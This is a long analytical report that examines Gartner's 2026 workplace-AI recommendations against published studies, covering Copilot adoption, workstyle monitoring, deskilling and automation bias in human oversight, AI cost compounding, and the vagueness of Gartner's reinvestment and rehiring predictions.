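The trial supports Gartner's contrast better than any of Gartner's own surveys, because it shows workers adopting a tool without their jobs adapting to it. But it can't show that retraining staff or redesigning roles would be worthwhile, because it didn't randomly assign firms to do either.

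The conditions also made adaptation unlikely. The typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot, and one or two people can't easily persuade a team to hold fewer meetings. Results were similar among workers who had more colleagues with Copilot, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The tool is old by the standards of late 2026, when AI agents can complete tasks that would once have filled someone's day. Giving such agents to staff might shift tasks between people even if management doesn't plan it. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although finding no change in meetings does little to promote the product.

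The differences between firms are perhaps the most useful finding for a CIO. Workers with access used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, and their earlier work habits about 12%. Training or management may account for the differences between firms, but the study had no data on either. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms and found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. A few firms may therefore have reorganised even though average meeting time did not change, but with 56 firms, chance alone would produce one or two apparent changes in each direction.

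A company could test Gartner's advice directly by giving AI to all its support teams and redesigning roles in a randomly chosen half of them. The results would support the advice if the redesigned teams resolved more enquiries than the others after six months, without making more mistakes. The Procter & Gamble experiment gives some reason for optimism, since technical staff with AI proposed more commercial ideas. But it was a one-day workshop and didn't involve changing anyone's job.

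### Redesigning work continuously

Gartner's HR analysts think redesigning work once isn't enough. They recommend "dynamic redesign", in which a company keeps changing its workflows, jobs, staff deployment and decision rights (who may decide what) as AI improves. *Dynamic redesign key to sustain AI-driven work transformation* (Gibson, 2026) reports their prediction that organisations able to do this will be twice as likely to sustain AI-driven changes to work by 2028. The prediction is hard to test because continuing to redesign work is nearly the same thing as sustaining the change.

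The idea has some merit when the tools change every few months. If a new model can handle refund disputes, a support team that reviews its roles only once every three years will waste a lot of time. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) also advises CIOs to redesign work before they hire. In Gartner's survey, 44% of CIOs named a shortage of technical talent as a major concern, so reassigning tasks may be quicker than finding people.

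Constant change has drawbacks that Gartner's analysts don't discuss. Staff need time to become good at a new routine, and managers need time to see whether it works. Suppose a support team takes six weeks to settle into a new way of handling complaints. If management changes the process every two months, the team spends three quarters of its time learning, and managers have only about two weeks of each cycle to see how well the new process works. A company would do better to review roles often but change them only when it has a clear reason.

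Dynamic redesign also needs a lot of data about how people work. Gartner recommends process mining, which uses software records to reconstruct the path of a piece of work, and task mining, which looks in detail at how people carry out each step. Both can show, for example, that an enquiry waits two days for an approval that takes one minute, and who was slow to approve it.

### Workstyle analytics and monitoring

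The same problem runs through workstyle analytics. IT Brew's *Workplace analytics vendors focus on how, not if, employees are working* (2023) sets out the three kinds of tool that Gartner includes:

- Employee productivity monitoring, which uses invasive methods such as time checks and audio or video observation.
- Workplace analytics, which looks at the patterns of teams rather than individuals.
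- Organisational network analysis, which maps who works with whom.

Gartner analyst Lane Severson told IT Brew that the tools were "all using essentially the same information". According to ActivTrak, which sells such software, Gartner put monitoring and workplace analytics into one category. The definition ActivTrak quotes from Gartner's 2023 Hype Cycle for Hybrid Work requires "responsible data use", but a CIO who follows the September release and shops for workstyle analytics will find products of all three kinds.

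The data can help staff. In a Gartner (2025) release, Tori Paulman, the spokesperson for the four shifts, described how software that observes workers' behavior can prioritize their tasks and recommend what to do next. The Dillon trial also made good use of such data. It relied on activity records from thousands of people, but the researchers did not see the content of anyone's work and reported only averages.

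Vendors also sell the software to managers who want to monitor employees. Prodoscore's *What Are Workstyle Analytics Solutions?* calls it a digital replacement for walking around to see what employees are doing, and lists monitoring in the background as an advantage. Scalable's *Four Teams That Can Unlock Success with Workstyle Analytics* suggests that HR look for signs of disengagement, such as an employee avoiding the company's core platforms, but the employee may also have found that a platform doesn't work. A week before the September release, Gartner published a client report, *Effective Strategies for Monitoring and Measuring Workforce Productivity* (Poitevin and Wilson, 2026). Its summary says that CEOs want to monitor productivity and that technology leaders should weigh the benefits and risks with legal and HR staff.

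Suppose one agent at the support company rewrites 80% of the AI's drafts about refunds. The AI may have the refund policy wrong, in which case the agent has found a fault that affects everyone. Or the agent may need training, or may be more careful than the others. A manager who looks only at speed will see a slow worker. Once agents know they are judged on speed, they have a reason to send drafts unchanged, which hides the fault and removes the check the company relies on to catch the AI's errors.

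ActivTrak lists seven questions that Severson has suggested companies settle before they measure anything, including who will see the data, what decision it will inform and how it will affect employees. For a company that wants to help its staff adapt, reasonable answers would be that managers see team results, employees see their own, and nobody uses these results to set pay or choose people for layoffs. The last condition matters most in a company that is already cutting jobs because of AI, where staff will expect any new measurement to be used against them.

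Team averages can reveal an individual's output. If five agents average 60 replies a day in June, and one goes on leave in July while the other four average 65, a manager can work out that the absent agent probably handled about 40 (5 × 60 − 4 × 65). Reporting only on larger groups makes this harder, and so does withholding figures for weeks when a team's membership changes.

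## Shift 3: keeping context, judgment and meaning

In its third shift, Gartner warns that companies increasingly risk losing context, human judgment and institutional knowledge as AI takes on more of their work. It advises them to design systems that improve decisions and keep people overseeing the work. The usual argument for this risk has several steps, some with much better evidence than others.

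### What a company could lose

The release doesn't define the three nouns in its heading, but its wording suggests these meanings:

- Context is knowledge of the particular case, for example that a customer has already called twice about the same fault.
- Judgment is the ability to choose well when the rules run out or conflict.
- Meaning is knowledge of why people carry out a process the way they do. It has little to do with whether they find their jobs fulfilling.

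Context, judgment and meaning all draw on institutional knowledge, which is what an organisation's staff know about how and why its work gets done. Much of this is unwritten because people don't think of it as knowledge. They remember it when a case requires it, so asking them to document the process before they leave will miss a lot. Company records may show that a support agent refused a refund, but they usually don't show what made the agent suspicious. An AI system or a new employee learning from those records can copy the decision without knowing the reason for it.

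Suppose the customer-support company waits 24 hours before refunding anyone who reports a duplicate charge. The manual states this rule without explaining it. Only an agent with 12 years' experience remembers that the bank cancels most duplicates overnight, so an immediate refund would often pay the customer twice. A team redesigning the process with AI would see an idle day and remove it. If 40 customers a week report a duplicate charge averaging $60, and the bank cancels 30 of them, the company would lose $1,800 a week (30 × $60), and few customers would complain.

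The agent's knowledge would be just as useful if the bank started cancelling duplicates within minutes. The wait would then be unnecessary, but only someone who knew why it existed could safely remove it.

### How the loss would happen

Gartner names the risk without explaining how it would come about. The usual argument goes like this:

1. AI takes over routine cases.
2. People get less practice.
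3. Their skill and knowledge decay, and newcomers never acquire them.
4. Oversight weakens because the people checking AI's work can no longer spot its errors.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes a similar argument about pathologists and treats their expertise as necessary for meaningful oversight.

The first step is already partly true. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites an analysis of over four million conversations with an AI assistant, in which people handed over the task in roughly 43% of cases and worked on it with the AI in the other 57%.

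If AI resolves the easy enquiries, experienced support agents may get more practice at the hard ones, but new agents lose the simple enquiries they would have learned the job from. Fan points to several economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors pick up unwritten skills.

### Whether experienced people lose skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

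Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI. This is a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than AI may have caused the drop. The centres did 1,382 procedures in total, up from 795, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could significantly affect how much they found. Even when they used AI, the doctors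 found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Hurried work or a change in patients could explain this, but so could a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for.

The study also doesn't fit the second step of the argument well. The doctors still did almost half of their procedures without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, their habits changed more than their ability, which may make the change easier to reverse.

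A newer trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
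| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish study's adjusted figure of 0.69.

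The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

Evidence from offices is scarcer but covers a longer period. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their case is closer to Gartner's concern than three months in a clinic, because a company could depend on a system for years before anyone had to work without it.

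### Whether newcomers learn less

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check what AI writes. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

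How people used AI seemed to matter. Four developers who left all the coding to AI took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more eager to learn. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

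Other trials support the idea that a tool's design matters. Fan describes one with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to a standard GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations.

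The support company's tool writes the whole reply, so it resembles the standard tutor more than the one that gave hints. The company could change the tool to ask trainees for a first attempt and then comment on it. That would save less time at first, but trainees would get to practise.

### Whether reviewers catch AI's errors

The argument ends with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

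| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, which supports the claim that oversight depends on expertise. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar effect in a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, where the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high at the more advanced level of training. But even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, and no patient's health was at stake, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

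Checking documents is closer to what most companies do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to verify figures that AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. People who had to type the correct value when they flagged an error corrected fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference.

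Training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, one of the investments Gartner recommends under Shift 2. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the problem.

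These experiments suggest that oversight can fail even when the reviewer's skill is intact, so Gartner's concern about oversight doesn't depend on the whole argument about lost practice. The full sequence is harder to establish because none of these studies followed the same people as they lost skill and then missed more errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it were true, the whole sequence would have only a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

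In January 2026, Gartner made a related forecast that decision-making would be poorer by 2030. The studies of automation bias make this plausible where AI is often wrong and people can't easily check it. But decisions get worse overall only if lost skill and misplaced trust do more harm than AI's help does good. AI support improved breast screening decisions in a Swedish trial, reviewed by Sánchez, of nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A forecast that covers all kinds of decisions would need evidence that such gains are unusual or won't last.

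### Why some loss may not matter

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Scientific American gives the example of satellite navigation, which has weakened people's ability to find their own way. Most drivers accept this because a wrong turn is usually obvious and easy to correct. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI tools spread. A company can probably let a skill go if the work can wait when the system fails and someone would soon notice an error. The duplicate refunds don't meet the second condition, since the company could lose money for months before anyone noticed.

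AI could also help preserve knowledge. Whenever an experienced agent overrides a draft, the tool could prompt them for the reason and save it for others. This might capture some of the unwritten reasons missing from a manual, because the agent would be explaining the decision while handling the case. But people can't always explain their judgment, and the tool would record the bank's overnight cancellations only if it suggested an immediate refund while the agent who knew about them was there to object.

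The strongest counterargument is that better models need less correction. Suppose the support company sends 6,000 replies a day. The invented figures below show how a better model can make up for weaker reviewers.

| | Wrong drafts per day | Share that agents catch | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, skilled agents | 300 | 70% | 90 |
| Current model, weaker agents | 300 | 50% | 150 |
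| Better model, weaker agents | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Better model with errors that are harder to spot | 120 | 20% | 96 |

With the better model, customers see fewer errors than at the start as long as agents catch more than a quarter of the model's mistakes. Agents may catch less than that if only subtle mistakes are left. The company would also need to consider how serious the errors are. One wrong promise to cover a customer's medical bill could cost more than 50 misspelled names would.

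### Whether the recommended technologies help

Gartner suggests three technologies for this shift, again without defining them:

- A conversational user interface lets people type or speak a request in ordinary language instead of working through menus and forms.
- A decision intelligence platform sets out how a company makes a decision, including the data, rules and predictions it uses, and tracks the results.
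- Generative UI (user interface) is a screen that AI builds as needed for a particular person and task.

Conversational interfaces could easily work against the aim. An agent who types "refund this customer" may never see the 24-hour wait or learn the reason for it. Someone who doesn't know about the wait has no reason to ask the system why it exists. If the agent does ask, the answer may be a plausible guess unless somebody has recorded the real reason.

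A fluent answer can also be hard to check. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly inspect an area AI has marked on an image, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably help, as Jabbour and colleagues found when clinicians received biased advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's written reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

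Generative UI could put the relevant policy and the customer's payment history next to a draft refund, which would make the draft easier to check. But if each agent sees a different screen, they will find it harder to teach one another, and an auditor may struggle to reconstruct what an agent saw before making a mistake.

Decision intelligence platforms fit the aim best because they require a company to describe its decisions. The support company could record the reason for the 24-hour wait, the name of someone who can explain it and a date for checking whether the bank still works the same way. But the platform would contain only what people thought to enter. If a company uses the platform to automate decisions completely, fewer employees will have a reason to read the explanation.

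All three could serve Gartner's aim better with some deliberate inconvenience. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose tools that introduce friction to encourage more critical trust. For instance, a refund tool could have the agent enter a decision before it shows its own. But rejecting a draft should take no more effort than accepting it, since the greenhouse gas experiment suggests that people let errors through when correcting them takes extra work.

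Regular practice without AI is another option, and it needn't reduce output much. At the support company, where AI lets agents handle 115 enquiries instead of 100, working unaided one day in 20 would lower the average to 114.25, a loss of under 1%. Practice may not be enough on its own, since the Polish doctors' results fell even though they often worked without AI. Staff may not cooperate either. In an early pilot of the coding experiment, 35% of the participants supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The company would have to switch the tool off for the day, then show agents their mistakes so that they learn from them.

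## Shift 4: making each use of AI cheaper than the last

Gartner's fourth shift is mainly about reusing parts of one AI application to build the next. Reuse is the likeliest way to reach "compound value", where each use of AI is faster, cheaper and safer to build than the last. The shift is connected to Gartner's prediction about companies that reinvest their gains from AI, because gains from earlier projects could pay for shared systems.

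### What could make costs fall

Gartner doesn't list the conditions in the release, but the customer-support company suggests some. Suppose it already has its reply-drafting tool and now wants one that checks refund requests. It could reuse:

- Shared data. Both tools need accurate records of customers, orders and payments.
- Components, such as the software that connects an AI model to the payment system.
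- Common tests. A set of 500 old enquiries with known correct answers can check both tools, and check them again whenever the company changes models.
- Safety controls, such as limits on who can see a customer's bank details.

Gartner gives similar advice elsewhere. *Scaling AI Means Closing the Risk Gap* (2026) recommends reusable components and written policies that engineers turn into automatic controls. It also advises spending at least twice as much on foundations such as data, security and staff skills as on AI tools. *The New AI Challenge Isn't Adoption. It's AI Spend* (2026) predicts that organisations that prioritise semantics, meaning a clear record of what their data refers to, "could" cut costs by 60% by 2027, though the word "could" makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

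The savings from reuse can be large. If the first application costs $1 million and each later one costs 20% less than the one before, the second costs $800,000 and the tenth about $134,000. All ten cost about $4.5 million, instead of $10 million without reuse. But the company may have to pay for the foundation first. If that costs an extra $2 million, the savings don't cover it until the sixth application.

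Reuse may also lower the cost per application once instead of steadily. Suppose $600,000 of the first application's cost pays for parts that all ten can share. The other nine then cost $400,000 each, for a total of $4.6 million. That is almost as cheap as when costs fall steadily, but the tenth application costs the same as the second, so by Gartner's definition the compounding has stopped. For costs to keep falling, the company would have to keep adding to the shared parts or getting better at using them.

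### What would stop the fall

Applications with nothing in common gain little from a shared foundation. The refund checker can use the drafting tool's customer records, but software that looks for cracks in pipes needs its own images, tests and safety rules. A company could keep costs falling by building only related applications, but it might miss a more valuable unrelated project.

Running costs may be a bigger obstacle. Vendors often charge by the token, a unit of about four characters of text. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030, providers would pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run a very large language model. But in August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of running AI for each agentic workflow, in which AI carries out several steps on its own, would rise more than fivefold through 2028. Both predictions could be right. If the price of a token halves but an agent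 uses ten times as many tokens to plan and check its work, the task costs five times as much.

The table adds invented running costs to the earlier example. The first application costs $100,000 to run in its first year, and each later one is more complex and costs 30% more to run than the one before.

| Application | Cost to build ($ million) | First-year running cost ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
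|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 3rd | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 5th | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 7th | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 10th | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.19 |

The total falls until the fifth application and then rises, even though the company keeps getting better at building them. Something similar could happen in customer support. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than it costs with many offshore human agents. Gartner blamed more expensive data centres, vendors ending their price subsidies, and more complex uses.

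Some companies are already trying to control these bills. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Uber had capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month, and that one employee at another business had spent over $150,000 in a month. By October, according to *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026), the debate had moved from whether AI works to whether companies can sustain the spending. Companies could probably economise, since Gartner says nearly all corporate AI use runs on the most expensive models. Sending simple requests to cheaper models would help, but a company can only make that saving once.

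Gartner's definition also covers only speed, cost and safety, not what an application is worth. Companies tend to build their best ideas first. If the first application brings in $1.5 million and each later one brings in 25% less than the one before, the eighth earns less than it costs to build, even though it is the cheapest so far.

Safety is also less straightforward than the definition suggests. A control that has worked in nine applications will probably work in a tenth, but a flaw in it exposes all ten.

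Many companies couldn't tell whether their costs were falling. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that only 26% of organisations have full, real-time information on what their AI systems cost to operate. To compare two projects, a company needs to record what each one cost to build and what it costs per completed task, but it doesn't need real-time figures.

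### Whether the four technologies compound

Gartner lists four technologies that can help with this shift. A technology creates compound value only if using it once makes the next use cheaper, and the four differ a good deal in how much they do this.

Domain-specific generative AI models, which developers train or adapt for one industry or type of work, probably fit this shift best. The support company could adapt a model to its products and policies once, then use it to draft replies, check refunds and coach new agents. The benefit would not extend to work outside that domain, and a new general model might outperform the adapted one within months.

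Vibe coding, or having AI write software from plain instructions, lowers the cost of every application without necessarily making each one cheaper than the last. If it halved the cost of all ten applications, they would cost $5 million in total, and the tenth would still cost as much as the first. It could also discourage reuse, because a team that can build its own customer database in an afternoon has less reason to use the shared one.

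The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 534 senior US leaders in April and May. Of those whose organisations were using or piloting software they had built in-house with AI, 94% said AI made development faster. But 72% of leaders at organisations investing in AI said challenges with such software were slowing progress. About a third named shadow IT, meaning software that staff set up without the IT department's approval. Vibe coding would do more to lower the cost of later projects if the AI had to build from a library of approved components and each project added to that library.

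AI-powered wearables, such as smart glasses, could produce data for later applications. A technician's glasses might record a difficult repair, and the company could use the recording to train new staff and later to build a diagnostic tool. But each worker needs a device, and the recordings raise the same monitoring problems as workstyle analytics.

Embodied AI is AI built into robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Once one warehouse robot has learned to handle a fragile parcel, the company can copy its software to the other robots at little cost. Adding another robot costs more than copying the software, and a new building may need its own safety checks. Software costs could therefore fall faster than the other costs.

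### The 75% prediction

By 2027, according to Gartner, competitors that "aggressively reinvest" their AI gains in innovation, modernisation and upskilling will have eclipsed 75% of the organisations that prioritise taking those gains as cost savings. Nobody could check the percentage as it stands, because the main terms have no measure:

- "Prioritize" could mean taking more than half of the gains as savings, or just naming savings first in a strategy document.
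- "Eclipsed" could refer to revenue, profit, market share or share price, by any margin.
- "Aggressively" sets no minimum for reinvestment.
- "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, under four months after the release, or the end of it, under 16 months after.

Many companies also belong in both groups, saving money and reinvesting it. The support company would do both if it cut its 13 spare posts, saved $780,000 a year in pay and spent $500,000 of that on a new product. In autumn 2025, EY (2025) surveyed 500 senior US leaders and asked those whose organisations had made productivity gains from AI what they had done with them. Only 17% said the gains had led to a smaller headcount, while 47% were reinvesting in existing AI, 42% in new AI, 39% in research and development, and 38% in training. These figures add up to well over 100%, so many leaders gave more than one answer.

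The number of competitors matters too. If every cost saver has three competitors that reinvest, and all four companies are equally likely to grow fastest, at least one of the three will outgrow the cost saver 75% of the time. So if "eclipsed" means that any one competitor did better, Gartner's prediction could come true even if reinvestment made no difference.

A checkable version could compare pairs of companies, all with revenue of at least $1 billion and productivity gains from AI in 2025. Each company that took more than half of those gains as savings would be paired with the company closest to it in size, in the same industry, that spent more than half on new products, newer systems and training. The prediction would be that the company that reinvested increases its operating profit faster between the 2025 and 2027 financial years in at least 75% of the pairs. Chance would produce about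 50%. Someone would still have to persuade companies to disclose how they used their gains.

The short deadline makes the prediction bolder than it looks. Cutting spending raises profit almost at once, while training and new products cost money at first and may take years to pay off. A company can also use its savings to lower prices and win customers from rivals that reinvest. A company with no promising projects would do better to keep the money than to spend it on poor ones.

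### Job cuts and returns in Gartner's surveys

Gartner's most direct evidence against cost cutting comes from a survey of 350 business executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their organisations all had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technologies. In May, Gartner (2026) reported that about 80% of these organisations had reduced their workforce. Those with higher returns on the technology were about as likely to have made cuts as those with modest or negative returns.

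Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that workforce reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return". Gartner didn't publish how many organisations were in each group, so the split below is a hypothetical example of what equal rates imply.

| | Cut staff | Did not cut staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher returns | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Modest or negative returns | 168 | 42 | 210 |
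| Share with higher returns | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The survey found that organisations that cut staff got exactly the same returns from AI as those that didn't. This counts equally against the idea that layoffs increase those returns and the idea that they reduce them, so it doesn't support Gartner's warning that cuts do harm.

The survey could also have missed a real effect in either direction. Only about 70 organisations had made no cuts, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The published results don't separate small cuts from deep ones. If struggling companies are more likely to cut staff, their poor results could hide a benefit from the cuts. But some of the damage Gartner expects, such as the cost of rehiring, might appear only later. Poitevin added that organisations improve their returns by investing more in skills and roles, but the release has no figures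 for this.

Another Gartner study suggests that saving money and innovating often go together. In *Forget Layoffs*, an undated Gartner article, about one in three teams using AI reported high productivity gains. Of these teams, 81% reported higher cost savings for their company than less productive teams did, and 71% reported creating more novel products. None of the gains led to a net cut in headcount.

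According to the same article, AI saves each person about five hours a week, but most of that time goes to tasks that add no value. A company has to prevent this waste before it can choose between saving and reinvesting the time. At the support company, 100 agents who each save five hours a week free 500 hours, but if 60% of that goes to extra meetings, only 200 hours are left to save or reinvest.

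Most companies may not have enough AI applications for compounding to matter yet. On 1 September, Gartner (2026) reported that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. The survey covered 1,303 respondents from January to April, all at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. About 11% of respondents didn't know what their own function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025.

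Gartner also reported that "high performers" had positive returns on 81% of their AI projects. It defines them as companies that constantly track returns, review their projects regularly and drop or shrink the weak ones. These practices sound like good management, but dropping weak projects could also raise the success rate if those projects are no longer counted. For example, a company with five successes among ten projects would raise its rate from 50% to 83% by dropping four failures, even if no project improved.

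### Independent evidence on productivity

The World Economic Forum's *Beyond the AI pilot* (2026) describes firm-wide productivity gains from AI as largely flat. It cites two working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 89% saw no effect on labor productivity over the previous three years, and the average boost was 0.29%. They expected a 1.4% boost over the next three. The survey ended in January 2026, so it mostly reflects older and less capable AI than companies can buy now.

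In EY's 2026 survey, by contrast, 98% of leaders whose organisations were investing in AI reported a positive return. These findings could both be accurate, because a tool that costs $20,000 and saves $30,000 has a positive return but makes no visible difference to the productivity of a company with 5,000 employees. EY also advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in positive findings.

The Forum's description fits its other source less well. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. They calculated productivity gains from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI. The average gain was 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected in 2026, and was positive in every broad sector.

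Their paper also comes closest to an independent test of reinvestment against cost saving. They asked firms that had invested in AI about their motives, and checked whether firms that rated a motive very or extremely important had larger productivity gains than other firms. The table shows the difference in percentage points, after allowing for sector and the other motives.

| Motive for investing in AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
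|---|---|---|
| Develop or improve products | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Reach or serve customers | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reduce labor costs | 0.2* | 0.4* |
| Upgrade capital | 0.0* | 0.5* |
| Develop the workforce | −0.2* | −0.6* |

\* Could be due to chance.

This supports Gartner's advice about innovation, but not yet its advice about modernisation or upskilling, which Baslandze and colleagues suggest take longer to pay off. It also doesn't prove that innovation beats cost cutting, because the 95% confidence interval for labor costs in 2026 runs from about −0.6 to 1.4 points, which includes the estimate for products. Cost reduction mattered somewhat more at larger firms, the kind in Gartner's survey of 350 executives. A firm's reason for buying AI is also not the same as what it does with the gains.

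The best evidence of cause and effect comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper covering more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Successful firms may adopt AI more readily, which would make AI look more useful than it is. The paper therefore assigns each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, which the European firm's own success shouldn't affect. It estimates that AI raised labor productivity by 4% on average, with no job losses in the short run. The estimate could still be wrong if something else helped the same kinds of firms on both continents.

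The paper also found that investment in software, data and training can add to the gains from AI. These are close to the foundations Gartner recommends, so this finding is probably the best outside support for the fourth shift. But firms that invest in data and training may also be better managed, so a company that just buys the same things may not get the full benefit. Medium and large firms also made most of the gains. A small firm with two or three AI applications has fewer chances to reuse a foundation, and might do better to rent one from a software vendor.

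## What the rehiring prediction says

Gartner's rehiring prediction is about people who have lost their jobs, unlike its 75% prediction, which is about companies. Gartner published the rehiring prediction at least three times in 2026, with the same 30% figure but different wording each time. The differences in wording affect whether anyone could show the forecast to be wrong.

### Three wordings in four months

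On 29 June, Gartner (2026) published an interview with Jan Bansch, one of its HR analysts, about the hidden workforce costs of AI. In it, Gartner said that "up to 30%" of workers displaced by AI were "expected to be rehired" by 2029. In the September release for CIOs, Gartner changed this to 30% who "will need to be rehired". On 28 October, Gartner (2026) told HR leaders that 30% of employees whom companies had "terminated and replaced by AI" "will be rehired", with the condition in the headline "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning".

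| Wording | Kind of claim | What would prove it wrong in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| June: "up to 30%" | A ceiling | Companies rehire more than 30% |
| September: "will need to be rehired" | A need | Nothing that anyone can count |
| October, text: "will be rehired" | An event | Companies rehire a share clearly different from 30% |
| October, headline: "will be rehired" if planning doesn't change | A conditional | Planning doesn't change, and companies rehire a share clearly different from 30% |

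Suppose companies lay off 1,000 people because of AI and have rehired 120 of them by 2029. The June forecast would be right, since 12% is below the ceiling. It would also be right if they had rehired only two. The October text would be wrong, because 12% is far below 30%.

The same result wouldn't show whether the September forecast was right. Gartner could say that companies needed 300 of the 1,000 people and failed to hire 180 of them, perhaps because they had no budget or hadn't noticed the damage. A company can also rehire people it doesn't need, for example because a manager wants a larger team. Researchers could ask executives how many of their former staff they need, but the answers would be opinions.

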